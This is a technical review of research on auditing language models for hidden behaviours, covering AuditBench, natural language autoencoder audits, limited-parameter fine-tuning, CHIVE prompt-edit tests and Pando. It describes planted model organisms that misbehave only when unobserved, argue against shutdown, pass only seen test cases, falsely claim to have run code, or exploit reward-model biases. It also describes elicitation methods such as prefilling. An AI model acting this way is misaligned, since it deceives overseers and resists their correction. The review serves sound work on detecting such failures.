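| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The activation oracle and steering towards confession were the best white-box tools, each beating the default investigator on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty worsened performance on every type.

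The effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the target model had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and had only supervised training against confession, the tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the equivalent models trained on demonstrations, they changed it by less than one percentage point. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 points for demonstrations.

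The best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, was just as uneven. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two types of model trained on documents, but in only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations, an estimate based on its overall rate of 58.0% and the 14 models in each type. On the hardest type, which combined demonstrations with KTO, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

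Text completion probably works so well on the first group because those models learned their behaviour from documents, and continuing raw text brings out similar documents. Outside an experiment, a model can develop an unwanted behaviour without being trained on thousands of reports about it, so the 58% figure is a poor guide to how often the tool would find a natural failure. The scaffolded tools did still beat the white-box ones on the same models.

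One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. On the easiest version of this model, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with the SAE, which showed latents for AI governance and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion. For the model that praises Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped, but the investigator succeeded with scaffolded user sampling in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. In user sampling, the target model writes the user's messages, and it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

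The comparison was somewhat uneven. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts, and the investigator couldn't get readings on its own prompts. The scaffolded tools accepted hints and could try 100 new prompts at a time. The SAE was also made for the original Llama model, so it may have lacked latents for whatever the fine-tuning added. AuditBench is strong evidence that these white-box tools, packaged this way, perform worse than well-organised prompting, but weaker evidence about how well a skilled person would do with the same white-box tools.

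### Why useful readings may not help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, they gave a language model a tool's output in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the investigator's results, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

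The investigator often ignored its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding may have helped by making these decisions for the investigator.

Tools could also distract the investigator. An investigator that read the Petri transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as the default investigator, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri such as self-preservation. In 41 of 64 runs, it identified a model that defers to users, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified a model with strong views about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Under honesty steering, targets often reported misalignment they did not have.

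Recognising a clue is easier than working out what it means. One model secretly wrote code that passed only the specific test cases it had seen. An SAE latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions was active, which is close to the answer, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator also misread black-box evidence. The Petri summaries plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, and the investigator attributed this to sycophancy.

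These losses compound. Suppose a tool provides a usable clue for 60% of models, the investigator consults the tool in half of the runs, and it understands the clue in a third of those. The tool can then help in at most 10% of runs. If the tool also distracts the investigator from the right answer in another 12%, the investigator would do better without it.

A more capable investigator might close some of this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and they expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. Until someone tests that, accuracy alone shows only that a tool's readings contain information, not that they would help anyone debug a model.

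The AuditBench researchers also found a real failure that nobody had planted. They used a language model to scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for unintended behaviour, and found that some targets continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO. A bug had caused it by putting a user's message in place of the assistant's answer in 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained, the rate on the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. This is only one case, and the symptom was easy to see once somebody looked, but the researchers found and repaired an unplanted failure by reading transcripts and training data.

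### The audit with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on the model from the 2025 game. Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the published game. To win, the auditor had to report that the model's odd behaviours exploited errors that the model had learned reward models were known to make, rather than just list the behaviours.

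According to Anthropic, the auditor without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The main one of these was an SAE which, like the NLA, was trained only on generic text. In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and then found a description that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The SAE showed latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

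This is a substantial improvement on a task at which the 2025 team without training data had failed. It is also the best evidence so far that examining a model's internals can reveal an unnamed cause. However, the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and Anthropic describes the game as a toy model of misalignment and recommends interpreting the results cautiously.

The task was probably easier for the NLA because its two components began as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights already reflected the invented documents. This is fair, since an auditor could do the same with any model whose weights they can train. But the NLA's success may come partly from having a copy of the model write about the documents, free of some of the training that stopped the original from disclosing them. AuditBench's scaffolded sampling tools exploit a similar weakness without using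 activations, so they are a natural baseline for the next version of this experiment.

The researchers also chose to train the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs on different layers.

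When the auditor could search all the model's training data, adding an NLA raised its win rate. Surprisingly, the auditor did better when it could search only the first part of the data, the pretraining text that contained the invented documents. When it had all the data, it assumed the problem came from later training and searched mainly there. When it had only the pretraining text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA didn't help in that case and was almost a distraction. The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions.

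So a text search of the right part of the data could make the NLA unnecessary. The NLA was most useful when the auditor had no data or was searching the wrong part of it. A developer normally has its own training data but may not know which part to search.

The NLA audit and AuditBench conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because AuditBench tests whether an investigator can identify the hidden behaviour, while the NLA audit tests whether an auditor can identify the cause of behaviours that are fairly easy to provoke. In the NLA audit, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of behaviours the auditor found. Together, the two experiments suggest that organised prompting is better for finding what a model does, and that an NLA can help explain why. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments also used different models, investigators and tools.

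### How the planted flaw affects the result

The way researchers plant a flaw may explain more of the disagreement. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a single topic changes its activations even on text that has nothing to do with that topic. They took 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, ran each through the model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

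$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $i$ indexes the passages, $j$ is the token's position, and $N$ is 10,000. If fine-tuning shifts an activation by $(1.2, 0.3)$ in a passage about volcanoes and by $(0.8, -0.3)$ in one about tennis, the average shift is $(1, 0)$. The parts that depend on the passage cancel out, leaving the shift that occurs regardless of the passage.

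The researchers interpreted this shift by inserting it into a simple prompt and recording which words the model predicted. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Steering the model with the shift produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. In tests on 33 models with planted behaviours or false beliefs, an agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

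AuditBench did not test this method, because its white-box tools read the fine-tuned model without comparing it to the original. Minder and colleagues think the traces are probably a form of overfitting to an idea that every training example shares, so the result may favour interpretability less clearly than it seems to. When they removed the shift, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated the traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

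The shop's assistant would probably carry a much weaker trace, since only 300 of its many training chats came from the postal strike. Failures in commercial models usually arise in even more varied training, so the large advantage in this study may be limited to narrowly trained models. The study's baseline was also plain prompting, which AuditBench found far less effective than scaffolded prompting.

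Tests of interpretability tools can give different results for the same behaviour, depending on how it was trained into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in a small open model, using up to seven training recipes for each. According to *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), conclusions about the tools depended strongly and unpredictably on the recipe.

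Wang and colleagues examined whether damage from fine-tuning could be the reason. They re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In one pair, both models showed the quirk about 71% of the time, but one had started to repeat itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens showed words related to the quirk more often in the other model. Researchers who checked only for the quirk would have missed the damage and might have blamed the tool. Wang and colleagues also found a link between general ability and logit lens results in Pando, another published set of models.

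They then trained their own models from Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions. Some of the models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, others chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others gave low doses to Asian patients. An auditing agent saw ten examples of a model's biased answers, questioned the model, and described the bias it suspected. A judge scored each description from 1 to 5. The study covered 163 models with three audits each.

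Black-box auditing succeeded more often on models that mentioned the bias more often in their step-by-step reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. When a model wrote that the patient's race called for a lower dose, for example, the auditor could read the bias almost directly from the reasoning. Some of the three biases were much harder to find than others, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between biases rather than between models with the same bias.

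Wang and colleagues found that all three of their white-box tools (honesty steering, an SAE and a relative of the logit lens) improved the scores for racial bias, which was the easiest bias to identify overall. For age bias, which was the hardest, steering lowered the score by 0.21 points. This pattern is awkward for the case for internals, because one would expect them to help most when a model's reasoning reveals least. However, the results come from one small target model and one auditor.

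General ability did not have a consistent effect either. Among models with racial bias, researchers reading the activations found more words related to the bias in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with gender bias, they found fewer such words in models that were better at chat ($-0.40$). More realistic models are therefore not consistently easier or harder to audit, so the published results can't be adjusted for realism with a fixed correction.

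Researchers do not agree on how to plant a realistic flaw in a model. Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, a version of the remedy that Minder and colleagues had proposed. In all six of their comparisons, adding chat data made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. For example, one set of chat data passed on its frequent bullet points, which appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning samples, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang and colleagues prefer to train the model on comparisons of good and bad answers, then average the new weights with the old ones to undo some of the damage.

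For now, a tool's success on one type of planted flaw is weak evidence that it will work on other types. Sheshadri and colleagues agree and recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future failure.

### Testing how quickly a model learns bad behaviour

One newer method uses a model's weights without trying to interpret them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a small, randomly chosen share $p$ of the trainable parameters. They then compare the result with full fine-tuning:

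$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after updating a share } p}{\text{behaviour score after updating everything}}$$

If limited fine-tuning gives a score of 48 and full fine-tuning gives 75, $R$ is 0.64. A model without the tendency should have a lower $R$. The share has to be large enough that some models learn the behaviour, but small enough that not all of them do.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. For example, one model then avoided warning users about obvious dangers, and another argued against being shut down. The researchers could not distinguish these models from well-behaved versions using ten kinds of prompting attack, including forced openings and role-play. They could distinguish every pair using limited fine-tuning that updated 5% of the parameters, and the training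 examples did not need to include the trigger. When they had no well-behaved version for comparison and tried all five behaviours on each model, they correctly identified the behaviour of every model except the one that left tasks unfinished.

They also tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. All seven had been trained with both demonstrations and KTO, the combination on which no tool had helped much in the main AuditBench experiments with Llama. The fine-tuning examples were related to each model's hidden behaviour but did not match it. For example, the model that opposes AI regulation was fine-tuned on answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did. However, the researchers had selected models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly. The test also checks for a behaviour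 that is already suspected, whereas the AuditBench investigator has to identify the behaviour without a prior suspicion.

Two further tests used failures that nobody had planted. Gemma-3-27B sometimes writes as if distressed after several turns of conversation. It learned to write this way blatantly with 5% of the parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, and a large search through possible prompts had already found examples. At 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for these false claims, and zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs.

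The Qwen result may overstate the method's power. Safety training discourages abuse and advice to take drugs, so almost any commercial model might learn these behaviours more slowly than it learns to overstate what it has done. A similar model that never fabricates results would make a better comparison. The Gemma test had fairer controls, Greek and birds, and Gemma also learned distress more easily than two other models of similar size.

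The method can check a list of suspected behaviours without anyone having to find the prompt that triggers each one. The shop could collect examples of insults, invented delivery dates and forbidden refunds, and see which of them its assistant learns unusually fast. Somebody has to supply examples of the suspected behaviour, or of something close to it, so the method can't search for a completely unspecified failure. It also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. In the first set of experiments, 993 runs took about 291 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, or roughly 18 minutes each.

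Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false positives or misses a hidden behaviour, or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. If it performs well in such tests, that will be a reason to give auditors access to weights, or to a fine-tuning service, even when no one can explain what the weights do.

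## Do internal readings predict what changes a visible failure?

Auditing games test whether a tool helps someone notice a failure or guess at its source. When a failure is already visible, like the shop's forbidden refund promises, the developer wants to know what causes it. But nobody knows the true cause in advance, so the developer has nothing to compare an answer with.

One way to judge an explanation is to test the predictions it supports. If late parcels trigger the promises, deleting any mention of the delay from a chat should stop them, while changing the customer's name should not. The shop can make both edits and count how often the promises still appear. This test, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability, applies in the same way to explanations based on activations and those based on reading the chat.

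### How CHIVE investigates a failure

CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline for automating prompt edits, does not use the model's activations. To build a test set, it took 4,714 prompts, most from real conversations between people and chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and rated how unexpected the behaviour was from 1 to 5. CHIVE investigated behaviours that scored at least 3 and appeared in at least 30% of the responses. For each one, Opus wrote a yes-or-no question about a single response, such as whether it misstates a function's range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that question for every response in every later experiment, so the rates are comparable.

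An agent running on Opus then edited the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times per behaviour, and sampled 30 new responses after each edit. A judge model scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and CHIVE kept investigations that averaged at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation cost about $1.90, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the judging. This excludes the cost of running the model under study, which the researchers hosted themselves.

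Gemma's mistake about `randomNum` nearly vanished when the agent renamed `max` and `min`. That edit alone couldn't show whether both names mattered or whether anything else in the script did, so the agent tried other changes.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed, to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
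| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Both renamed, to `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Both renamed, to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

The error is common only when both names suggest limits, and the surrounding script doesn't affect it. Gemma usually did the function's arithmetic correctly and then contradicted it in the summary, so the names apparently override a calculation the model has just done.

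The agent was less careful about a rival explanation, that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to stay helpful. It marked this as refuted because the error persisted when the prompt asked Gemma to point out bugs, even though that request had halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect such flaws in the written explanations, so they score tools only against the measured rates.

### A test of three tools

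Each investigation produced up to two true and two false claims. Each claim included a description of a behaviour, its usual rate, and a prediction that a particular edit would change that rate by at least 30 percentage points. To exclude borderline cases, a claim counted as true only if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false only if the change was at most 15. The false claims came from ideas the agent had thought worth testing, so a predictor could not dismiss them as silly.

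The researchers then removed claims if the cause was vague, the result did not recur, or the edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline it had only the transcript, and in the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to one tool. With an activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about the activations there. With a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it chose up to 32 tokens per call. For each token, the NLA returned a description of the activation, and the SAE returned the 15 most active latents with their labels.

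None of the tools helped on either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. On the claims about Gemma, Opus had an AUC of 0.814 from the transcript alone, 0.812 with the SAE, 0.810 with the activation oracle and 0.808 with the NLA. GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 without tools and about 0.81 with each one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793 without tools, but only 0.746 with the SAE and 0.654 with the NLA.

Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to rule out the possibility that the predictors had used the tools badly. They allowed 2, 5 or 10 calls, and 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call. Differences from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and none was distinguishable from zero. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token. They rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the instructions and settings overnight. Restoring the claims they had filtered out made no difference,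 and neither did letting Qwen3-8B reason before it answered. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had worked on NLAs, so they knew the tools well and had no obvious reason to want this result.

### Readings that rarely connect cause and effect

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour it might affect, but rarely connected the two. For 479 true claims about Gemma, a judge model checked whether any NLA description the predictor had requested explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for 3 claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the transcript raised the share only to 1.2%.

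Weaker hints were more common. At least one description supported the proposed link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But most of these hints repeated what a reader could already see in the transcript, and adding them to the baseline's predictions raised AUC by only 0.001.

Sometimes a reading added information that the transcript lacked. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code, `*&a5`, as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. From the transcript, the predictor gave a probability of 0.25 that Gemma would repeat this explanation if shown the snippet alone. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly referred to compiler optimisation but to nothing specific to decompiled code. This suggested that Gemma had memorised the association, and the predictor correctly raised its estimate to 0.72.

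In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user had not mentioned, "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The predictor got this right without the NLA, having noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor that saw them concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

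The predictor also tended to treat the absence of a link in the readings as evidence that there was no link. When the NLA changed the predictor's answer, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Narrow fine-tuning leaves ideas in a model's activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. But the cause of a natural failure is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, so an auditor has no reason to single it out when a description mentions it. This may explain why an NLA can help in an auditing game but fail here.

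### What follows for claims about a model's motives

Karvonen and colleagues treat their test as a proxy for questions that nobody can settle by running an edit, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested changed its behaviour.

The proxy is imperfect. Predictors could read activations but not steer or patch them, because that would come close to running the experiment. The result is therefore not evidence against steering or patching. All three tools relied on activations, and finding causal links might require access to weights or circuits. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly.

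Anthropic often uses these tools in its system cards to describe what a model believed. In a post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues give the example "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This claim describes a state of mind, and no prompt edit would directly refute it. But it is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it thought the bypass illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that tool outputs are only suggestive evidence for causal claims, and that researchers should ideally check such claims by changing the prompt or the activations. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

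This standard seems right, and the comparison with a transcript reader would take little work to add. By that standard, Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence than any description of an activation, because the researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested and measured what happened.

One possible defence of NLAs is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for other experiments to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this too, using four cases from the NLA paper. They described each behaviour without its cause to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training had ended before the paper appeared, and asked each for five guesses at the cause, ten times per case. For the replies in the wrong language, the malformed training pairs were among the first three guesses in all ten samples from Opus 4.1 and in six of ten from Opus 4.5. For the misreported tool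 result, both models listed the published cause first every time.

The people who wrote these descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier, and someone would still have to work out which guess was right. But the language-switching case now looks like weaker evidence for NLAs, because asking a chatbot might have prompted the same search of the training data.

### Models that explain themselves well, badly or not at all

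The model itself is another easy source of explanations, but the reasons it gives can be wrong. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 television shows in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed this to the show's popularity. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to judge claims about their own transcripts. After training on about 37,000 claims, Qwen3-8B came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 working from the transcript alone. But Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen's behaviour just as well from the same data, so Qwen does not seem to have used private knowledge of its own workings. When models were trained to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong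 ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

Internal tools should be more useful when a model explains itself badly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by controlling how honest the explanations were. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to give yes-or-no answers according to a hidden decision tree. In one scenario, the input describes a car in ten fields, including its price, colour and condition, and the answer is whether to buy it. Each tree uses one to four of the fields, and a one-field tree might recommend every used car and no new ones.

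A third of the models learned to give the true reason with each answer, a third to give no reason, and a third to cite a false rule that used different fields. An investigator then received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus at most one other source of information. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs to predict the model's answers.

Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much any tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new input $X$. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

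$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output carries about the answer beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input provide. If the model's explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If $I$ is 0.005 nats, the gain can't exceed $\sqrt{0.0025}$, or 5 percentage points.

The most successful tools used gradients to measure how sensitive an answer was to each token. With $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ as the model's scores for the two answers, and $e_t$ as the vector that represents token $t$ at the input, the token's score is

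$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

A field's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A variant called relevance patching (RelP) uses modified rules to carry the calculation back through the network. For one car, in a model that simply recommended used cars, RelP gave condition the highest score, 7.85, compared with 6.82 for price. The table shows how often each investigator predicted the model's answers correctly.

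| What the investigator had | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Examples and RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Examples and plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Examples and the logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Examples and an SAE | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
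| Examples and circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Examples and a vote among random trees | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

Asking the models for their reasons worked better than any internal tool when the reasons they gave were true. RelP beat asking by 3.3 points when the models had learned no reasons and by 5.6 points when the reasons were false. The logit lens, the SAE and circuit tracing never improved on the ten examples by more than half a point.

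RelP was considerably better at identifying which fields mattered. For models without reasons, it raised the investigator's score from 61.6% to 78.4% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. Much of that advantage did not carry over to the predictions, because the investigator still had to work out exact thresholds for fields such as price. RelP's lead over the examples alone was largest when there were few examples, at about 10 points with three.

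The last row of the table makes these gains look smaller. A program generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten examples, and let the rest vote. It used no activations, but scored only 0.2 points below RelP when the models gave false reasons. However, the program relied on the fact that the rule was a small decision tree, which a real investigator wouldn't know.

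The limit of ten random examples also favours internal tools, because a developer can usually choose the inputs and query a model as often as needed. Zhong and colleagues themselves established which fields each model used by changing one field at a time and checking whether the answer changed. This required 10,000 trials per field, but no access to the model's internals.

Their analysis of why most tools failed is probably more useful than the accuracy figures. For five of the car fields, they measured how much of the variation in a tool's scores depended on which field it was scoring, and how much more depended on whether the model's rule used that field. The shares were 3% and 56% for RelP, and 47% and 2% for the logit lens. No SAE method they analysed exceeded about 2% for use in the rule. SAE latents for car brands were active because the prompt mentioned a brand, whether or not the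 brand affected the decision.

This closely resembles the failure in the CHIVE test, where the NLA's descriptions mentioned the relevant part of the prompt without indicating that it mattered. CHIVE did not test gradient methods, and doing so would be an obvious next step. The results from *Pando* might not carry over, since it used planted rules, clearly labelled fields and a small model. The gains are also hard to increase. An AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and improved on RelP's accuracy by only one or two points.

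### Wrong tokens on ordinary benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied a close relative of RelP to failures that nobody had planted. They ran small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks, found the token at which each answer first went wrong, and asked why the model had preferred it to a better one. If $\ell$ is the model's score for a candidate token and $h_i$ is the vector for token $i$ in the text so far, that token's relevance is approximately

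$$R_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta\ell}{\partial h_i}, \qquad \Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}}$$

Suppose $h_i$ is $(2, 1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -3)$. Then $R_i = 1 - 3 = -2$, which is negative, so this token favours the right choice rather than the wrong one, as a positive value would indicate.

One prompt asked for a Shakespearean-style travel itinerary with no commas. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, but it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

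Two of the researchers checked the findings independently. They thought a heat map of relevance was enough to show what had gone wrong in most of the failures they analysed in following instructions (IFEval), long tasks with tools (GAIA2) and coding (EvalPlus). On the MATH benchmark, a substantial share of failures stayed unexplained even after they traced relevance through the model's layers. In one case, the model wrote that $1.0175^{20}$ was about 1.4 and then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The researchers think explaining such arithmetic mistakes may require analysing individual neurons.

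These results cover only about 200 of the 926 failures that Tan and colleagues collected. To be included, a failure had to involve a single wrong token that the model clearly preferred, and replacing that token had to put the answer back on track. Failures that build up over many steps don't fit this method.

It is also unclear how much the heat maps explained, because nobody compared the researchers' conclusions with those of people who saw only the prompt and the wrong answer. If a model uses a comma after being told not to, people could guess without a heat map that it gave the instruction too little weight.

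An intervention provides better evidence. Masking the tokens with the highest relevance, about two on average, turned the model away from its wrong choice. A developer could find such tokens without gradients by masking each one in turn, which is easy for IFEval inputs because they average 54 tokens. GAIA2 inputs average more than 12,000 tokens, so scoring every token in one pass would save a lot of work.

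To study how failures disappear during training, Tan and colleagues also collected instruction-following failures from an early checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B and computed relevance for the same cases at later checkpoints. The preference for wrong tokens weakened and relevance shifted towards the right ones, with the largest change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of fine-tuning. They interpret this as evidence that training corrected the failures by making the model attend to the task.

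The data don't fully support that interpretation. Relevance is a breakdown of $\Delta\ell$, so it will tend to fall whenever $\Delta\ell$ does, whatever the reason. The researchers also chose cases that the model got wrong at one checkpoint, so some would probably have looked better at other checkpoints by chance. A developer who only wants to know when a failure went away could run IFEval on every checkpoint.

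## Tracing a failure to the training examples behind it

The shop may know that late parcels trigger the forbidden refund promises but still have to search 50,000 old chats, with no reason to suspect the 300 from the postal strike. It wants to rank the chats by how much each contributed to these promises, with those 300 near the top. Researchers call this task training data attribution.

Any method can produce a ranking of training examples, so researchers check a ranking by removing the highest-ranked examples, retraining the model, and comparing the result with removing the same number at random. Anthropic did not report this check for the half-translated training pairs that it blamed for Claude's replies in the wrong language. Several studies from 2026 did run retraining checks, on rankings based on gradients, activations or only the text of the examples. Using only the text is the cheap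 option, because a language model can read and score an example for about a tenth of a cent.

### Influence functions and their shortcuts

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on training example $z$, which is high when the model predicts the example badly. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be any number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability that the shop's assistant promises a refund in a test chat. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive the standard formula:

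$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained weights, $\nabla$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

At the trained weights, the training examples' gradients cancel out, so the gradient of the average loss is zero. Giving $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon\nabla L(z)$ to this gradient, and the model's weights shift to lower the loss on $z$ until the gradients cancel again. The Hessian $H$ describes how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes in each direction, so the shift is $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. The shift is small in directions where the average loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. The dot product of the shift with the gradient of $\phi$ gives the change in behaviour.

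Suppose the shop's model has a single weight, $\theta$, the refund in pounds it offers for any late parcel. It trains on three ordinary chats with a refund of 0 and one strike chat with a refund of 8, and the loss on a chat with refund $y$ is $(\theta - y)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 2$. The behaviour is the offer itself, so $\phi = \theta$ and its gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is 2. For the strike chat, the gradient of the loss is $2(2 - 8) = -12$ and the influence is $-1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-12) = 6$. For an ordinary chat, the gradient is 4 and the influence is $-2$.

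Removing one chat of four changes its weight by $-\tfrac{1}{4}$. The formula predicts that the offer will fall by 1.50 without the strike chat and rise by 0.50 without an ordinary one. Retraining gives a fall of 2.00 and a rise of 0.67. The estimates have the right signs and order, but they are too small because the formula assumes a change in weight much smaller than a quarter.

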